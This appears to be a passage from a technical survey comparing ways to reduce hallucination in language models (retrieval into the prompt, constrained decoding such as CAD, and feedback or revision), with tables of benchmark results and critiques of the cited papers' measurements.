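A language model retains no information between calls. If its weights and decoding rule stay the same, criticism of the first draft can affect the second only through the prompt. Scoring the first draft is therefore feedback, while writing the next draft is input fusion with a longer input. Revision has the same limits as input fusion, so the model can still repeat the mistake.

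In the conversation tests, the message could be as simple as "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." The table shows the effects of evidence and feedback separately. For conversations, it gives word overlap with the passage a human speaker had relied on, and for the Wikipedia questions, the F1 score of the answers.

| Test | ChatGPT alone | With evidence | With evidence and feedback |
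|---|---|---|---|
| News conversations | 26.7 | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| Customer service | 31.3 | 34.1 | 37.4 |
| News conversations, right passage supplied | 26.7 | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| Customer service, right passage supplied | 31.3 | 45.6 | 52.8 |
| Questions about Wikipedia text and tables | 0.6 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

Evidence contributed more than feedback in every row except the second. The paper's text attributes gains of about 10 and 6 points in the two kinds of conversation to retrieved evidence, but those figures include the effect of feedback. Evidence alone added 8.3 and 2.7 points.

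The gains from feedback call for some caution because the program that triggered another attempt measured much the same thing as the final score. On the Wikipedia questions, where the program measured recall, feedback raised recall from 14.8% to 33.9% but precision only from 7.1% to 8.9%. In customer service, responses became more than a third longer, and four automatic measures of quality fell.

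Part of the gain could come from a second attempt. To test this, Peng and colleagues had ChatGPT answer twice and kept the higher-scoring response. This helped slightly, but much less than a fixed message telling ChatGPT that its first response had failed. More detailed criticism made no further difference. In customer service, responses scored 37.4 after the fixed message and 37.1 after comments that ChatGPT wrote on its own draft.

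### Keeping supported answers and decoding the rest again

A failed check can also change the decoding rule. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, combine all three ways in a procedure for short answers:

1. The model reads a passage and a question and writes an answer in the ordinary way. This is input fusion.
2. A program checks whether the answer appears word for word in the passage. If it does, the program returns it unchanged. This is feedback.
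3. If it doesn't, the model also answers without the passage, which shows what it remembers.
4. The model answers again with the passage, this time using context-aware decoding (CAD), a soft constraint. If necessary, it tries once more with Instructive Decoding, which compares the usual prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage.
5. The program returns the first new answer that passes the check. It rejects one that repeats the remembered answer when the passage favours a different one.

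On multiple-choice questions, the program can make step 5 a hard constraint by blocking the letter of the remembered option before the model answers again.

The main test used six open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some passages contained altered answers, which counted as correct, and the rest were unaltered. Scores are F1 for short answers and accuracy for multiple choice. The number of tokens processed is given relative to a single ordinary answer. The third and fourth rows are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

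| Procedure | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 60.3 | 74.7 | 67.5 | 1.00 |
| CAD for every answer | 68.1 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 1.18 |
| Check, then ordinary decoding again | 66.7 | 75.4 | 71.0 | 1.56 |
| Check, then CAD | 71.2 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 1.46 |
| Full procedure | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 1.71 |

This comparison comes close to isolating the effects of decoding and feedback, since every row uses the same models, questions and passages. CAD alone adds 2.8 points to the average, the check with ordinary retries adds 3.5, and the check with CAD adds 6.1. In this test, the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, 6.3 points.

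The check helps because CAD does different things to different answers. Let S mean that the passage already contains the first answer. The average change in score is

change = P(S) · Δ_S + P(not S) · Δ_not S

where each Δ is the average change within that group. On ordinary passages, the first term was −3.4 points for CAD and the second was +1.3, which gives the overall loss of 2.1. The full procedure leaves the first group alone, so its terms were 0 and +2.3. It spoiled only 4 of 24,639 answers that had been correct on ordinary passages.

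Lee and colleagues also tried other ways to choose which answers to replace, keeping the number of replacements the same. Replacing the answers to which the model had given the lowest probability gained 2.2 points on short-answer questions, compared with 3.6 for the word check. When the passage had been altered, the word check flagged 99.5% of the answers that came from memory, while low probability flagged only about 54%. Models often give high probability to answers from memory, which is a problem for any system that, like FLARE, searches only when the model's probabilities are low.

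A word check would still accept 1928 as the bridge's opening year, because that date is in the record. It also measures only faithfulness to the passage. When one altered passage dated Ireland's independence to 1971, the procedure replaced the model's correct answer, 1922, with 1971, and the test counted this as a success. The method would need a different check for long answers, which seldom repeat a passage word for word.

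*Return or Revise?* (2026) handles a similar choice with a trained model, which takes the evidence and the draft as input and selects either the draft or a revision. The paper reports that reducing the passages to their titles lowered accuracy by only 0.41 to 0.89 points. Two training runs of the unchanged model could differ by as much as 0.43 points, so the text of the passages apparently contributed little to the decision.

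### Citing while writing or afterwards

The most direct comparison of timing is *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), which tests methods that write an answer and its citations together against methods that add citations to a draft. All but one method used Llama 3.1 8B. Two annotators from a university library examined 100 examples for each method and dataset. The cited evidence supported every claim in 69% of answers when the model cited as it wrote, and in 78% when it cited afterwards. The paper calls this answer correctness, but it measures faithfulness to the cited sources. Citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection appeared in 41% of answers when the model cited as it wrote and 37% when it cited afterwards.

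Saxena and colleagues report a trade-off between citation correctness and coverage on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Citation correctness is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, and coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the output. Citing during writing had 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while citing afterwards had 75% correctness and 74% coverage.

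Those figures come from two elaborate methods that differ in more than timing, and the paper reports one of them as 75% in its text but 77% in its detailed results. Comparing methods that both use plain retrieval shows the effect of timing more clearly.

| Questions | Correctness, citing during writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing during writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
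|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (claims) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage on every set, though only slightly higher on the scientific papers. Neither approach was consistently more correct. The coverage figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same way, yet one method scored 88% for recall and 27% for coverage on FEVER.

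Retrieval usually affected citation correctness more than the timing of the citations did. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citations written with the answer, and from 21% to 67% for citations added afterwards. ALCE was an odd exception, where citations added afterwards scored 88% without retrieval and 34% with it.

Earlier results, including those from the ChatGPT test by Gao, Yen and colleagues, favoured retrieval before writing. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes another evaluation in which retrieving first did well but needed a full training set.

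On FEVER, the methods that cited afterwards received a fixed statement and could only attach a source to it, not change it. If the statement wrongly gave 1934 as the bridge's opening year, even the best possible search could only find a record that contradicts it, and the error would remain. The comparison therefore tests references and doesn't show whether checking a draft makes it more accurate than supplying the evidence first.

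### Why separate papers give no ranking

A full comparison would test input fusion, constrained decoding and evidence-based revision on the same model, questions and evidence, first separately and then together. No known study does all of this, but several cover part of it. *Accept or Repair* varies decoding and feedback but always supplies the passage, and its repairs use no new evidence. The Grounded Decoding experiments compare decoding rules with plain RAG but include no revision. KGR's small tests compare revision with putting triples in the prompt. Prasad and colleagues added all three kinds of intervention one after another, but to image generators.

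Results from separate papers can't replace a direct comparison, because how well a method does can depend on the test. CAD, for example, did well in the Grounded Decoding experiments and badly in the Adaptive Regime Routing ones.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the method. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a procedure that rewrote unsupported claims in answers. The share of answers containing a hallucination fell by 28.4 percentage points when judged by a Qwen model, 20.9 by a Llama model and 1.5 by a Gemma model, so rewriting might rank near the top or near the bottom depending on the judge. Under all three judges, deleting unsupported claims left fewer hallucinations than rewriting them. But deletion also removes information, and the paper's measures of how much survives are crude. In one case, a repair replaced a claim about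 ambiance with a sentence about the menu, and every measure counted the content as retained.

The studies also start from different error rates and define success differently. A method that halves the errors of a 2023 model may have little to correct in a current one. Following a false passage counts as success in some decoding tests but as an error in any test of factuality. In their survey of graph-based systems, Liu and colleagues interpret each result within its own study's data, models, access and budget, and decline to pool the results into a ranking.

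Developers also can't assume that improvements at separate points will add up, although they nearly did in *Accept or Repair*. Liu and colleagues describe a case in GNN-RAG, which uses a graph network to find candidate answers for a language model. Removing connections from the graph improved the network's predictions but worsened the language model's answers, apparently because it broke the paths linking the question to the answer.

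### The three ways side by side

The three ways also suit different errors. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an otherwise correct answer with one unsupported modifier, where a local revision preserves more of the useful text. If the model lacks the fact, it needs evidence, either before or after the draft. If it has the evidence but answers from memory instead, a decoding rule may help.

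The table splits decoding constraints into hard and soft, and feedback into scoring and revision. The figures come from the experiments described earlier. They show how large each problem and overhead was, but they can't be compared across rows because the models, tasks and hardware differed.

| Way | Access needed | Guarantee | Typical failure | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input fusion | the prompt | the model received the text | The search misses the fact. Retrieval problems made up 71.5% of errors in the 2026 news test. | a search and a longer prompt, plus more model calls if the system searches repeatedly |
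| Hard constraint | control over each token, or a provider that applies the rule | the constrained text stays within the permitted set | The right fact is missing or hard to reach. With ReFactX, Llama 3.3 answered 61% of Mintaka questions, compared with about 98% from memory. | a 95-gigabyte index and nearly 1 millisecond per token for ReFactX |
| Soft constraint | token probabilities, or a provider that applies the rule | no particular answer | It disturbs good answers. CAD lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 64.0% where passage and memory agreed. | about twice the time per token for Grounded Decoding (25.0 milliseconds against 12.5) |
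| Feedback by scoring | the finished text | released text has passed the check, if the system withholds the rest | The check approves false claims. Checkers with search approved 36–66% of unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench. | about 3 to 107 searches per answer |
| Feedback by revision | the finished text and an editor | none, unless the result must pass another check | The checker misses the error. The chemistry system missed 81% of wrong formation energies. | about 1.75 times as many model calls for the chemistry system |
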